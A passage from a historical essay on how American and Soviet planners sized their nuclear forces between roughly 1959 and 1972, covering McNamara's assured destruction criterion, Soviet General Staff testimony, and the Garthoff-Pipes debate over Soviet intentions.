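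An earlier dispute had already shown how little anyone knew about the threshold. Advocates of "minimum deterrence" in the late 1950s thought a threat to kill roughly ten million people would suffice. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, replied that this was only a quarter of the inhabitants of the 135 largest Soviet cities. If Soviet leaders in a crisis thought the United States was very likely to strike first and kill 150 million people, they might prefer to attack first and lose ten million.

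Wohlstetter and Rowen thought that threatening ten million deaths would definitely not be enough to deter an attack in every likely crisis, and that 150 million would be more than enough. They wanted to be able to threaten many times ten million deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation, but conceded that "no exact line can be drawn." Using Enthoven and Smith's population figures, McNamara's later criterion comes to between 49 and 62 million deaths. That is within the range Wohlstetter and Rowen left open, but so are 30 million and 120 million. In their example, Soviet leaders attack because they fear an American first strike. Building more American missiles could increase that fear as well as the retaliation the Soviets would face if they attacked.

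Payne argues that no number of weapons has a predictable deterrent effect. He thinks McNamara's method became popular because it seemed to answer a very hard question with mathematical precision. He allows that some of its assumptions about the opponent may have been reasonable during the Cold War, which weakens his case against McNamara somewhat. But even a reasonable assumption about Soviet leaders would not justify choosing 20 per cent over 10 or 40.

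McNamara's defenders can answer that a budget needs a stopping point even if nobody can calculate the right one. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter (1974) traces this argument to Navy analysts who calculated in 1957 that destroying the enemy's population would take at most 1,000 megatons, while attacking its strategic forces would take at least 10,000. In a later study, they argued that the megatonnage needed to attack forces had practically no upper limit, because the enemy could always add more targets. Leitenberg (2026), in a history of American counterforce weapons, similarly argues that large cities are few and cannot move, so a planner who aims at them arrives at a fairly stable number of weapons.

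Wohlstetter disagreed, pointing out that governments had always built armies to fight other armies that could grow, and nobody had proposed aiming those armies at villages to prevent an endless race. Governments also have other uses for their money. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the first part of the same study, he mocked a 1958 forecast that a contest between missile forces might drive the West to build half a million missiles, which would have cost more than the American national product.

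He was right that cost would eventually have stopped the growth, but McNamara faced a request for 10,000 missiles and needed a reason to refuse long before the country ran out of money. Assured destruction gave him one. He could use it to refuse requests without knowing anything about Soviet leaders, but it was not evidence of what those leaders feared or how many missiles they wanted.

### The choice of 1,000 Minuteman

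The figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles predates the standard later used to justify it. In his 1961 memorandum, McNamara recommended 900 in protected silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos alone. McNamara wanted a force that could strike back at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites while holding other weapons in reserve to threaten cities, and he rejected one that could destroy only cities.

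McNamara argued that the larger forces the services had requested would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy very little extra. This was true of large cities, where either force would destroy 79 per cent of the floor space on his middle estimates for 1967. It was less true of military targets. In his worst case, the services' force would destroy 78 per cent of the supporting Soviet airfields, compared with 7 per cent for his own, and 96 per cent of the unprotected intermediate-range missile sites, compared with 2 per cent. Whether the extra weapons were wasteful therefore depended on whether he expected a nuclear force to destroy military targets as well as cities.

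Most of Kennedy's advisers thought even McNamara's proposed forces were larger than purely military grounds could justify, according to Taylor's 1961 *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*. They asked why 41 Polaris submarines had to threaten 200 cities when the 29 already on order could threaten about 150. They also observed that the analysis McNamara used to refuse the Air Force suggested that he could manage with less than he had proposed.

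By August 1963 McNamara had raised the goal to 1,200 Minuteman missiles and made assured destruction his main argument for it. An official who reviewed this argument wrote a sceptical comment, which the Office of the Historian has published. The comment includes the Pentagon's estimates of what an American second strike could do in 1969 with different numbers of Minuteman and all other American forces unchanged.

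| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected case | Industry destroyed, expected case | Population killed, worst case | Industry destroyed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 70% | 18% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 82% | 25% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 88% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 73% | 90% | 33% | 55% |

In the expected case, the United States could meet the later criterion without any Minuteman missiles, using only its bombers, submarines and other missiles. The entire Minuteman force was insurance against a much worse outcome. The estimates were also uncertain. In 1961, McNamara's middle estimate of Soviet deaths from his proposed forces was roughly a third of the population or more, less than half the expected figure of 1963.

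The worst case combined six unfavourable assumptions, including more Soviet missiles than expected, greater Soviet accuracy, less reliable American weapons and a nationwide Soviet programme of fallout shelters with some missile defence. The reviewer calculated that even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, all six would occur together only once in 64 times (½ to the sixth power). This calculation treats the six as independent, but a single intelligence failure could make several of them come true at once, which would raise the odds. However, an even chance for each worst case was already a generous estimate.

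The reviewer thought the case for 1,200 missiles was too imprecise to rule out 950, which would save about $1 billion over five years. The Pentagon had also argued that the additional 250 missiles would limit damage to the United States by destroying Soviet weapons before launch. By its own figures, they would reduce American casualties from 84.5 million to 81 million. Washington finally built 1,000 missiles. If we interpolate in the table, that force would destroy about 46 per cent of Soviet industry in the worst case, slightly less than the standard required.

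The reviewer also compared three years of planning. McNamara had justified the missile force in 1961 mainly by its ability to attack Soviet forces, in 1962 by its ability to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. Over the same period, the estimated number of urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750, but the planned number of American long-range missiles stayed near 2,000. A covering note suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest numbers the armed services would accept. Its writer also worried about giving a target to "Goldwaterism", the hawkish Republican politics of Senator Barry Goldwater, and suspected that Enthoven would respond to the criticism by changing the rationale and keeping the figures.

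McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later gave much the same explanation. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he said that McNamara had picked "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. McNamara's figure of 1,000 was restrained compared with the Air Force's requests, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 and which Bundy described as the politically important alternatives.

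Other officials reached similar numbers by a different method. A memorandum from the period, held by the National Security Archive, proposes one reliable Minuteman for each Soviet target that the United States would have to hit quickly. Its author found that known targets required 1,000 missiles and that contingencies would require more, so he regarded 1,200 as a sensible minimum. He based this number on Soviet military targets and did not factor in how many people a retaliatory strike might kill.

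In the two-sided model, overestimating the rival's threshold is an error in T. Suppose 100 surviving weapons would deter B, but A plans for 200. B still wants 100 surviving weapons of its own, and each weapon can destroy half a weapon on the other side. A then settles at about 333 weapons and B at about 267, compared with 200 each if A had judged B correctly. A's mistake adds about 133 weapons to its own force and 67 to B's, even though B has misjudged nothing.

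### What the war plan aimed at

The official plan for using American nuclear weapons was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. SIOP-63, the version that took effect in autumn 1962, assigned 18 per cent of American weapons to cities and industry and most of the rest to Soviet forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005). McNamara turned to assured destruction in December 1963 and announced it in February 1965, but he never rewrote the plan. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that SIOP-63 continued to shape American war plans until the mid-1970s.

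General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told the magazine that "we never targeted cities," which is true in a narrow sense at best. Many military targets were in or near cities, missiles were inaccurate, and warheads were large, so the planned attacks would still have killed tens of millions of civilians. Both McNamara's critics and his defenders could find support in the plan, because it aimed mainly at military forces but would also have destroyed Soviet society.

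McNamara was not necessarily deceiving anyone, because a government can use one test to decide how many weapons to buy and another to decide where to aim them. According to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, in 1964 he still called his strategy "damage limiting", with assured destruction as its first objective. He kept some counterforce targets because he thought that attacking Soviet bomber bases could save American lives if deterrence failed, and that a force useful only against cities would not convincingly protect allies.

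But the plan also allowed the United States to strike first. Burr and Savranskaya describe an option for preemption on "unequivocal" warning of a Soviet or Chinese attack. A separate *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian describes another option that the Joint Chiefs wanted to preserve for such circumstances. Once most Soviet strategic weapons were destroyed, the United States would threaten the surviving population until Moscow accepted American terms. A force that can do this must be much larger than one that only retaliates against 200 cities.

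Soviet leaders could notice the difference without seeing the war plan. In his 1967 speech McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a society. He justified the other 1,800 or more by saying that many might fail to survive or arrive, and that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". To Moscow, the surplus could just as easily look like preparation for a disarming attack. The Press' *U.S. Nuclear Power* (1967), a newspaper report from that March, says McNamara acknowledged that the Soviet Union feared an American first strike, a fear he considered contrary to American tradition and policy.

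In their November 1961 memorandum, Kennedy's advisers had already asked whether building more than was clearly needed to retaliate against cities might lead Moscow to begin a major build-up that it would otherwise avoid. They found the question difficult to analyse with any confidence. As a remedy, they suggested telling the public that the American build-up was slowing down.

### Forecasting too few Soviet missiles

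McNamara did not expect a major Soviet build-up. In April 1965 he told an interviewer that he saw no sign of Moscow seeking a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. The CIA agreed and expected the Soviet Union to have 400–700 operational ICBMs by 1970. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it had 1,440 by then. The United States still led in 1968, with 1,054 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 858 according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but its build-up had been levelling off since 1965.

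In 1974 Wohlstetter tested the popular belief that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He found 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972 in the annual reports Secretaries of Defense gave to Congress between 1962 and 1972. He preferred these reports to the National Intelligence Estimates because they contained precise numbers and directly supported budget requests. The Secretary also claimed that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the Estimates.

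| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range above the actual number | Top of range above the actual number | Average ratio of middle forecast to actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.77 |

The middle of the American range exceeded the eventual Soviet force in only two of 51 forecasts. These ratios understate the error for missiles, because much of the future force was already built or under construction when the Secretary made each forecast. Counting only additions that the Soviet Union had not yet started, Wohlstetter found that it built about three times as many new ICBM launchers and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the middle forecast.

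The fifty-one forecasts are weaker evidence than fifty-one independent forecasts would be. They came from only two Secretaries of Defense, who repeatedly predicted the same build-up, so one mistaken belief could produce dozens of errors. The direction of the errors is still clear, and an office that hoped to frighten Congress would not have produced these forecasts.

Wohlstetter himself blamed mirror-imaging. Many Americans thought a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter because they could destroy the main cities. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964–65, so these Americans concluded that Moscow had little reason to build many more. Wohlstetter admitted that McNamara never held this view consistently. The embarrassment of the missile gap had also made low numbers seem more sensible to the forecasters.

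The CIA had given other reasons, namely that the United States would detect any Soviet attempt to match its numbers and build still more, and that the Soviet economy could not easily bear the cost. This forecast assumed that Soviet leaders would see that a race was futile and stop, as Enthoven's office would have advised, even if they did not share McNamara's idea of enough. Mirror-imaging therefore explains part of this error as well, although the analysts were assuming that Soviet leaders would reason like American economists more than like American believers in minimum deterrence.

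Air Force intelligence disagreed with the CIA about both Soviet aims and the future size of Soviet forces. It believed that Moscow wanted superiority. That belief had misled it during the missile gap, but now moved its forecasts in the right direction. This does not show that the Air Force understood Soviet leaders better, because a forecaster who always expects a larger force will be closer to the truth whenever the rival builds one.

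Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, replied to Wohlstetter in his 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson Paul S. Warnke describes the exchange in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019). The elder Warnke did not dispute the forecasts. He thought pursuing an advantage was pointless, whoever was ahead, and proposed that the United States suspend many of its weapons programmes and see whether Moscow did the same.

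The grandson also wrote that Wohlstetter had thought American spending too low. Gregory Jones, who had worked with Wohlstetter for more than twenty years, objected in a letter printed in Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) that Wohlstetter had never claimed this and had favoured reductions to equal levels. The grandson replied that Wohlstetter had picked the one measure that suited him. He argued that American officials had regularly overestimated Soviet missile accuracy and progress with multiple warheads, and that the United States was well ahead in the total number of missile warheads. Wohlstetter's narrow finding survives this criticism, because an error about accuracy does not correct an error about the number of launchers. But the finding does not show that Washington underestimated Soviet power as a whole. The National Institute for Public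 Policy (2021), which Payne headed, has nonetheless built on Wohlstetter's work to argue against blaming the arms race on American programmes.

The United States still had enough weapons despite the low forecasts. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (Department of Defense, 1966), McNamara's December draft memorandum to the President, acknowledged that Moscow was deploying protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's NIE had predicted, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the Pentagon had based its programme. The worst-case planning that had made the force so large also partly made up for the mistake about Soviet intentions.

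The model gives the same result. Suppose A owns 1,000 weapons, needs 100 of them to survive a first strike, and expects B to stop at 200. If each of B's weapons destroys half a weapon on average, A expects to keep 900. If B builds 1,440 instead, A keeps only 280, which is still nearly three times what it needs. A's earlier overbuilding leaves it with enough weapons even though it badly misjudged B's sizing rule.

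## 1965–1975: Why Moscow did not accept assured destruction as its standard

The Americans who expected Moscow to stop at a few hundred missiles assumed that Soviet leaders would reason like McNamara's economists. Soviet planners knew that reasoning well. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990, called McNamara's calculation of how many weapons a country needed "very reasonable" in an interview recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He added that both the United States and the Soviet Union had then far exceeded McNamara's limit.

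Western writers who tried to explain this often failed to separate three claims: that Soviet leaders believed in deterrence, that they thought they could win a nuclear war, and that they accepted mutual vulnerability as stable. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can destroy the other's society in retaliation and neither can prevent it. A government may believe in deterrence, and fear retaliation too much ever to attack, but still see its own vulnerability as a danger it should reduce. Soviet testimony supports the claim about deterrence. It contradicts the claim about winning, at least for the best-informed leaders, and mostly contradicts the claim about stability.

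### The witnesses

John Hines, a former American army officer who had analyzed Soviet forces, interviewed Soviet officials from around 1990 until late 1994, mostly for BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The published volume covers 22 Soviet officers, weapons designers, officials and researchers, and seven Americans, including the former Secretaries of Defense James Schlesinger and Harold Brown. The Soviet interviewees included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, and Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the main missile research institute. Danilevich, who had led the writing of the General Staff's secret three-volume manual on strategy, met Hines repeatedly over almost five years.

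Hines and colleagues worked from a list of questions. Many witnesses disliked tape recorders, so only some of the records are transcripts. Others are based on notes or are summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Hines tried to question people separately from their colleagues, and he returned to the best informed to check their answers.

The witnesses were often recalling events from twenty or more years earlier, and they had reputations to protect. Generals, for example, could blame the arms industry for the size of the arsenal. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, left the army in 1977 because he felt that his superiors were suppressing or ignoring his division's best work, and suppression is a main theme of his testimony. Danilevich's account often agrees with his, but Tsygichko had worked under Danilevich's guidance in the early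 1970s, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Secrecy could also mislead an honest witness. Senior people from the missile forces told Hines that they had never practised or studied limited nuclear strikes. Danilevich replied that the General Staff had planned such strikes without involving them. According to Burr and Savranskaya, even the project's sponsor, Andrew Marshall of the Pentagon, was not entirely satisfied with the findings, and he doubted that arms manufacturers had decided the size of the Soviet forces. The testimony is most convincing where a witness admits something that reflects badly on his own institution.

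### Deterrence by a force that could fight

By the late 1960s, according to Burr and Savranskaya's summary of the interviews, Moscow accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role. In Moscow's view, American leaders must never believe that they could attack the Soviet Union without terrible consequences, or feel safe enough to impose their will on Europe. Akhromeev told Hines that once a nuclear balance existed, deterrence held for both sides. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), describes the Soviet concept of deterrence as deeply held and very simple.

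The concept was simple partly because it used the same weapons for deterring and for fighting. According to Danilevich, General Staff officers said they had a policy of deterrence but a "strategy of overwhelming destruction". If they could no longer hold off an attack, they wanted to be able to destroy the United States decisively. He recalled that the military had developed its nuclear weapons for military missions, and that politicians introduced the word "deterrence" later. The General Staff believed that the ability to fight made the threat believable, but an American who found a Soviet missile designed for a military mission might conclude that Moscow did not believe in deterrence.

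Marshal Andrei Grechko, the Defence Minister until 1976, insisted that Moscow would answer any nuclear attack, even one with a single battlefield weapon, by using its whole arsenal. A limited nuclear war would devastate Europe and the western Soviet Union but leave the United States out of range of the weapons in use, so Moscow hoped that threatening to strike America at once would make Washington afraid to start one. Danilevich doubted that Soviet leaders would have carried out the threat, and thought they would have paused to ask whether they needed to. Official doctrine was therefore partly bluff, and Americans who read it as a plan could not tell which parts were meant only to frighten them.

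Soviet officers also thought about preemption because a surprise attack might have left them with no missiles to launch. For much of the 1960s, Danilevich said, Moscow had only 200–250 missiles that could reach the United States. Crews kept them unfuelled, stored their warheads separately, and needed at least five hours to prepare them for launch.

In the one-sided calculation, the surviving share was therefore close to zero. If only one missile in a hundred survives, a planner who wants 100 survivors needs 10,000 missiles. McNamara's standard assumed a force that could absorb an attack and then retaliate, which the United States had and the Soviet Union did not. Moscow's remaining option was to fire when it saw signs that the Americans were about to fire, so as "not to be late", in Danilevich's words.

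Around 1970 the Soviet Union acquired large numbers of the missile Americans called the SS-11. It was kept in its silo fuelled and with its warhead attached, so it could be ready in minutes, which made retaliation a real possibility. Many specialists still doubted that retaliation would work. Viktor Surikov, who had spent over 30 years building and testing missiles, told Hines in 1993 that the basic Soviet posture was preemption. The best-informed military and civilian leaders did not believe that their missiles, launch systems and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively.

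Akhromeev remembered it differently. He said that preemption had not been technically possible until very recently, and that the leadership would have taken so long to decide that Moscow could only have struck in response anyway. Hines reconciles the two accounts by arguing that officers would have preferred to strike first, but were so pessimistic about managing it that they made extensive preparations to launch on warning or to retaliate.

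Soviet political leaders were more reluctant than their officers to consider preemption. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin categorically forbade even discussing it, although it remained a military option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The American war plan also contained a preemptive option, so Soviet officers had reason to fear an American first strike in a crisis.

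Soviet planners also remembered Germany's surprise attack of June 1941, which destroyed much of their army and air force within weeks. Danilevich cited the German victories of that year as proof that an army can outnumber its enemy and still suffer a crushing defeat. Like McNamara, Soviet planners prepared for the worst plausible case, but they had lived through theirs. Danilevich said they expected the worst because of 1941, and that "because of that we produced more than was necessary."

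This way of thinking made extreme estimates easier to accept. Around 1971 Sergei Blagovolin, then just out of university, worked on a study of American industry. He estimated that within a few months of mobilising, the United States could be producing 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. According to Blagovolin, whom Hines and colleagues interviewed in 1991, officials used this estimate to justify Soviet weapons programmes through the 1970s and 1980s. Blagovolin and his fellow analysts had mistaken a rival's capacity for its plans, as had the Americans who in 1957 forecast 500 Soviet missiles.

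### Whether anyone could win

Danilevich described the years from 1960 to 1965 as a period of "nuclear euphoria". In 1962 the Defence Ministry adopted a doctrine that called for a preemptive strike on the United States and a land offensive across Europe that was supposed to take no more than ten days. Soviet officers thought their country would survive an exchange that destroyed America because its territory was larger and its industry less concentrated. After Khrushchev's fall in 1964, the General Staff began to consider how many nuclear weapons the enemy had.

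Burr and Savranskaya report that a 1968 Defence Ministry study found the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The finding seems to have had little effect. Danilevich recalled that officials deciding how many weapons to build did not consider what would happen if either side used them. Hines and colleagues took this as support for Tsygichko's view that such research did not reach decision-makers until the early 1980s.

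Political leaders heard the same conclusion at least once. In 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took part in the last of three General Staff exercises on the effects of an American first strike. According to Danilevich, the briefers told Brezhnev that an attack with 70 per cent of America's strategic weapons would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry and spread lethal radiation across its European part.

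The exercise included three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was to press the button. Danilevich, who stood nearby, remembered him turning pale. His hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise.

When Danilevich told the story again three months later, he named other Politburo members as present, gave a wider range of radiation levels and listed other military losses. Such variation is normal after twenty years, but historians should treat the individual figures with caution. The main point is harder to dismiss, because a general who had spent his career preparing for nuclear war had little to gain by describing how much it frightened his commander-in-chief.

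Eighty million was about a third of the Soviet population, so the projected losses exceeded McNamara's criterion for both people and industry. The comparison is inexact because his standard was for retaliation, while the exercise assumed that the Americans had struck first. Brezhnev's reaction also doesn't show how much damage was needed to deter the Soviets, since he might have found eight million deaths just as unacceptable. But it makes it very unlikely that the threshold was far above what American forces could already threaten.

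Danilevich's superiors on the General Staff withheld the summary he had written of the study because they thought it would damage morale and resolve. In later studies, analysts lowered the predicted destruction by assuming that more warheads would miss or fail to explode and that fewer would burst near the ground, where they cause the most fallout. Danilevich said that these adjustments made nuclear war look more bearable and made officers somewhat more willing to fight one. The political leaders never took part in such an exercise again.

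In Hines's *Series of six interviews*, Tsygichko described similar suppression of research on Europe. In 1972 and 1973 his institute found that if the Soviet Union struck every NATO airfield with nuclear weapons, the prevailing winds would carry heavy contamination over Soviet forces and allies. In another model, the two sides used only 2 per cent of the nuclear weapons available to them in one sector of the front. Losses were still so great that military operations stopped for two days, and it was doubtful whether they could resume.

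The General Staff spent six months checking the work on Europe and confirmed it. Tsygichko said that Marshal Viktor Kulikov, then chief of the General Staff, nonetheless ordered him to change his conclusions or retire. He refused and kept his job, but Kulikov restricted the findings so tightly that they never reached the planners of routine exercises.

According to Tsygichko, Kulikov knew that the findings were correct. Accepting them would have meant admitting that nobody could win a nuclear war, which contradicted Marxist-Leninist dogma, and would have weakened the case for military spending and for thousands of officers' posts. Field commanders therefore kept practising with maps on which contamination formed neat shapes their troops could drive around. Their superiors had kept the evidence from them, so they expected to fight with nuclear weapons.

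Even the informed officers gave somewhat inconsistent accounts. Akhromeev told Hines that neither side would win and that by the early 1970s even the more conservative generals saw no real military use for nuclear weapons. Danilevich denied that the General Staff ever reached the second conclusion. In September 1992 he said that planners had thought they could win by striking first and then using their general superiority, and that belief in survival had lasted until the early 1980s. But in December he said that by the 1970s they had concluded there was "no chance in hell" of surviving. The adjusted studies had separated official planning from private belief, so he may have been describing one in September and the other in December. He may also have misremembered the dates.

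### Why vulnerability did not look stable

Soviet leaders who did not expect to win a nuclear war could still object to leaving their people undefended. In June 1967 Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, while the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. McNamara argued there that Soviet defences would force the United States to build more offensive missiles. Kosygin was angry and, as McNamara later recalled, answered that defence was moral and offence immoral.

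The two-sided model helps explain McNamara's argument. On Hoag's figures, a side that wants to threaten 56 cities needs 100 surviving weapons if the cities are defended, but only 70 if they are not. If neither side has a defence and each weapon can destroy half a weapon on the other side, both settle at 140 weapons.

If B alone defends its cities, A must increase its force to 180 weapons. B then needs 160 weapons for 70 to survive an attack by this larger force, so it must build 20 more missiles in addition to paying for the defence. But this happens only if A insists on being able to destroy as many Soviet cities as before, and Kosygin could reasonably ask why his government should help the Americans do that.

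Kosygin was interested in missile defence but had forbidden his officials to discuss preemption, which suggests that such interest is not always a sign of planning to attack. He seems to have wanted to avoid a nuclear war and to save as many people as possible if one came, as most governments have in most wars.

Soviet officials also argued among themselves about how to protect their next generation of ICBMs, in a dispute so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". One camp favoured large numbers of cheaper missiles in lightly protected silos, which would be useful mainly if Moscow fired them before American warheads arrived. The other wanted heavily protected silos, so that enough missiles would survive to retaliate.

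The dispute was also a contest between two designers and their patrons. Khrushchev had favoured Vladimir Chelomei, while Mikhail Yangel was a long-standing ally of Dmitri Ustinov, who then oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, advised Brezhnev on strategy and supported more survivable missiles, according to Burr and Savranskaya.

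In the summer of 1969, the Soviet leadership chose protected silos and a force that could retaliate, but it allowed both designers to keep building missiles. Danilevich said that when patrons backed competing designers, the usual solution was to produce everything.

Protecting missiles has the opposite effect from protecting cities. In the baseline, each side wants 100 weapons to survive an attack and owns 200. If B strengthens its silos so that each of A's weapons destroys only a fifth of a weapon instead of half, B needs about 133 weapons. A then faces a smaller force and needs only about 167, so B's stronger silos save both sides money.

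Moscow nonetheless went on building. Danilevich cited a teaching he attributed to Lenin, that the Soviet Union must have every weapon its opponents had. Under this rule, what the Soviet Union needed depended on what its opponents had, so there was no natural point at which to stop. The arms industry also wanted orders.

Soviet officers also did not expect protection to last. In the early 1970s the United States began to deploy MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target), which could let one missile threaten several silos. Danilevich said this was extremely unsettling to the General Staff. He also thought stronger silos would eventually be useless, because an accurate enough warhead could jam a silo's doors or disrupt its controls however thick the concrete was. In the model, an advance in accuracy or in the number of warheads raises k, so a force that was large enough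 last year may no longer be.

Many American theorists thought mutual vulnerability ended the competition. Danilevich accepted that each side could do unacceptable damage to the other under any conditions, but he called this a theoretical conclusion, because in practice some weapons might go unused or nobody might be willing to press the button. He said that fear of such surprises drove the Soviet Union to keep modernising. He was speaking about the Gorbachev years, when Soviet forces were far more survivable than in 1970, so the General Staff probably felt no safer earlier.

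Burr and Savranskaya report that virtually all of those interviewed thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs seemed to show American silos close together with relatively little protection. The Soviet high command inferred that such exposed missiles must be meant for a first strike. This looks like mirror-imaging, since Soviet officers had planned to fire their own exposed missiles first. The evidence is mixed, though, because Danilevich remembered American silos as better protected than Soviet ones.

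### Garthoff and Pipes

In the 1970s American specialists had to judge Soviet beliefs without these interviews. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and historian who had served on the American delegation to the strategic arms talks, argued that Moscow had accepted mutual deterrence. He later wrote that deterrence was "a crucial element" of Soviet state and military policy from 1963 until 1987, in a passage that Hines quotes at the front of his thesis.

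His best evidence was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, in which the two governments agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. Each could defend only two areas, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one area each. Five years after Glassboro, Moscow had given up the right to protect most of its cities. A government that expected to fight and survive a nuclear war would have had strong reasons to refuse these limits.

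Sceptics replied that the Soviet Union had given up little, because its defences did not work well, and had stopped an American system with better technology. It also kept its air defences and civil defence programme and continued to develop larger missiles. The testimony partly supports them. Keldysh had advised against major spending on missile defence, and as late as 1992 Danilevich said that nobody had the means to intercept ballistic missiles. He also recalled that the military had strongly opposed the decisions made in the arms talks. The military gave way because refusing concessions would not have solved the main problem, that a nuclear war would destroy the country.

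Moscow may therefore have signed the treaty for practical reasons, without changing its philosophy. But the sceptics' argument also counts against the idea that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. If they knew that missile defence would not work, they had little reason to think their cities would survive.

Richard Pipes made the opposing case in 1977 in Commentary's *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight & Win a Nuclear War*. Pipes was a Harvard historian of Russia who had led Team B, an outside panel of intelligence critics. He was responding to an interview with Paul C. Warnke, by then head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who regarded Soviet talk of winning as primitive and wanted to educate Moscow out of it. Pipes thought this was arrogant and dangerous. He argued that the Soviet military had a serious doctrine of its own, which Americans refused to see because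 it differed from theirs. According to Pipes, Moscow believed that the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war and "emerge a viable society", and did not regard such a war as mutual suicide.

Soviet political leaders sometimes said that nuclear war would be suicide. *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, a 1980 newspaper account in the Christian Science Monitor, describes the counterargument that such statements hid the real intentions in military doctrine. It was reasonable to distrust Soviet public statements, but this argument made the theory of Soviet intentions almost impossible to refute, because both talk of victory and denials of it counted as support. The 1972 exercise is better evidence than either kind of statement because Brezhnev was not performing for foreigners. The General Staff also hid its studies from its own field commanders, which it would not have needed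 to do if the studies had predicted victory.

That concealment helps explain why a careful reader of Soviet military writing could agree with Pipes. The officers who wrote about attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes", a phrase Tsygichko remembered, often believed what they wrote, and the analysts who knew it was wrong worked in secret.

Pipes was right that Moscow had not adopted the American theory, that its officers prepared to fight and if possible to strike before the enemy did, and that it wanted superiority. "Of course we strove to achieve superiority, just like you did," Danilevich said. But Pipes was wrong to conclude that the leaders expected the outcome of a war to be tolerable. Garthoff was right that fear of retaliation governed their decisions about war, though the evidence does not show that they were content to remain vulnerable or had a fixed idea of how much force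 was enough.

Some of the most senior Americans seem to have seen this at the time. Burr and Savranskaya note that the former officials Hines interviewed, including Schlesinger, generally agreed that Soviet leaders believed in deterrence, avoided risks and did not think a nuclear war could be won. Government analysts argued more crudely. Hines recalls that the evidence was ambiguous and that both camps attacked anyone who said so.

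In the early 1980s he stressed Soviet preparations for conventional war to rebut colleagues who thought Moscow would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Some officials took him to mean that Moscow was about to start a conventional war, which he did not believe. Pipes was among those who commented on drafts of his thesis, and so could respond to its findings before it was finished.

In the model's terms, Garthoff's evidence is mainly about the Soviet deterrence threshold, and Pipes's is mainly about the Soviet sizing rule. Suppose that 100 surviving American weapons would deter Moscow, but that Moscow builds 400 weapons for reasons of its own, and every two of them can destroy one American weapon. The United States then needs 300 weapons for 100 to survive an attack.

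Suppose an American planner knows that Moscow is easy to deter and infers that it will stop at 200 weapons. The planner builds only 200, all of which a Soviet first strike could destroy. Another planner correctly expects 400 Soviet weapons but takes them as proof that Moscow would accept twice as much damage, and so builds 400, which is 100 more than needed.

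## 1969–1979: Parity as a political demand

Soviet planners who built in proportion to American forces were following a relative sizing rule. In the 1970s many Americans came to want one too, although they agreed that each side could already destroy the other in retaliation. They demanded parity, meaning rough equality of nuclear forces by whatever measure the parties accept. The Soviet government also demanded equality, but the two governments disagreed throughout the decade about what had to be equal.

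### From superiority to sufficiency

Richard Nixon promised nuclear superiority in his 1968 campaign. When he became President in January 1969, he learned that the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States during his eight years out of office, according to a State Department volume on his security policy. A week after the inauguration, a reporter asked him what superiority could mean when both sides had more than enough weapons to destroy each other. Nixon replied that parity would not necessarily prevent war, because wars usually start when each side thinks it can win, but that superiority might drive the weaker side to build more (*The President's News Conference*, 1969). He preferred the word "sufficiency", which the reporter had attributed to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger.

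Krepon (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) explains the choice of word as a way out of a political problem. Soviet negotiators would not acknowledge American superiority, and American hawks would have attacked Nixon for giving it up.

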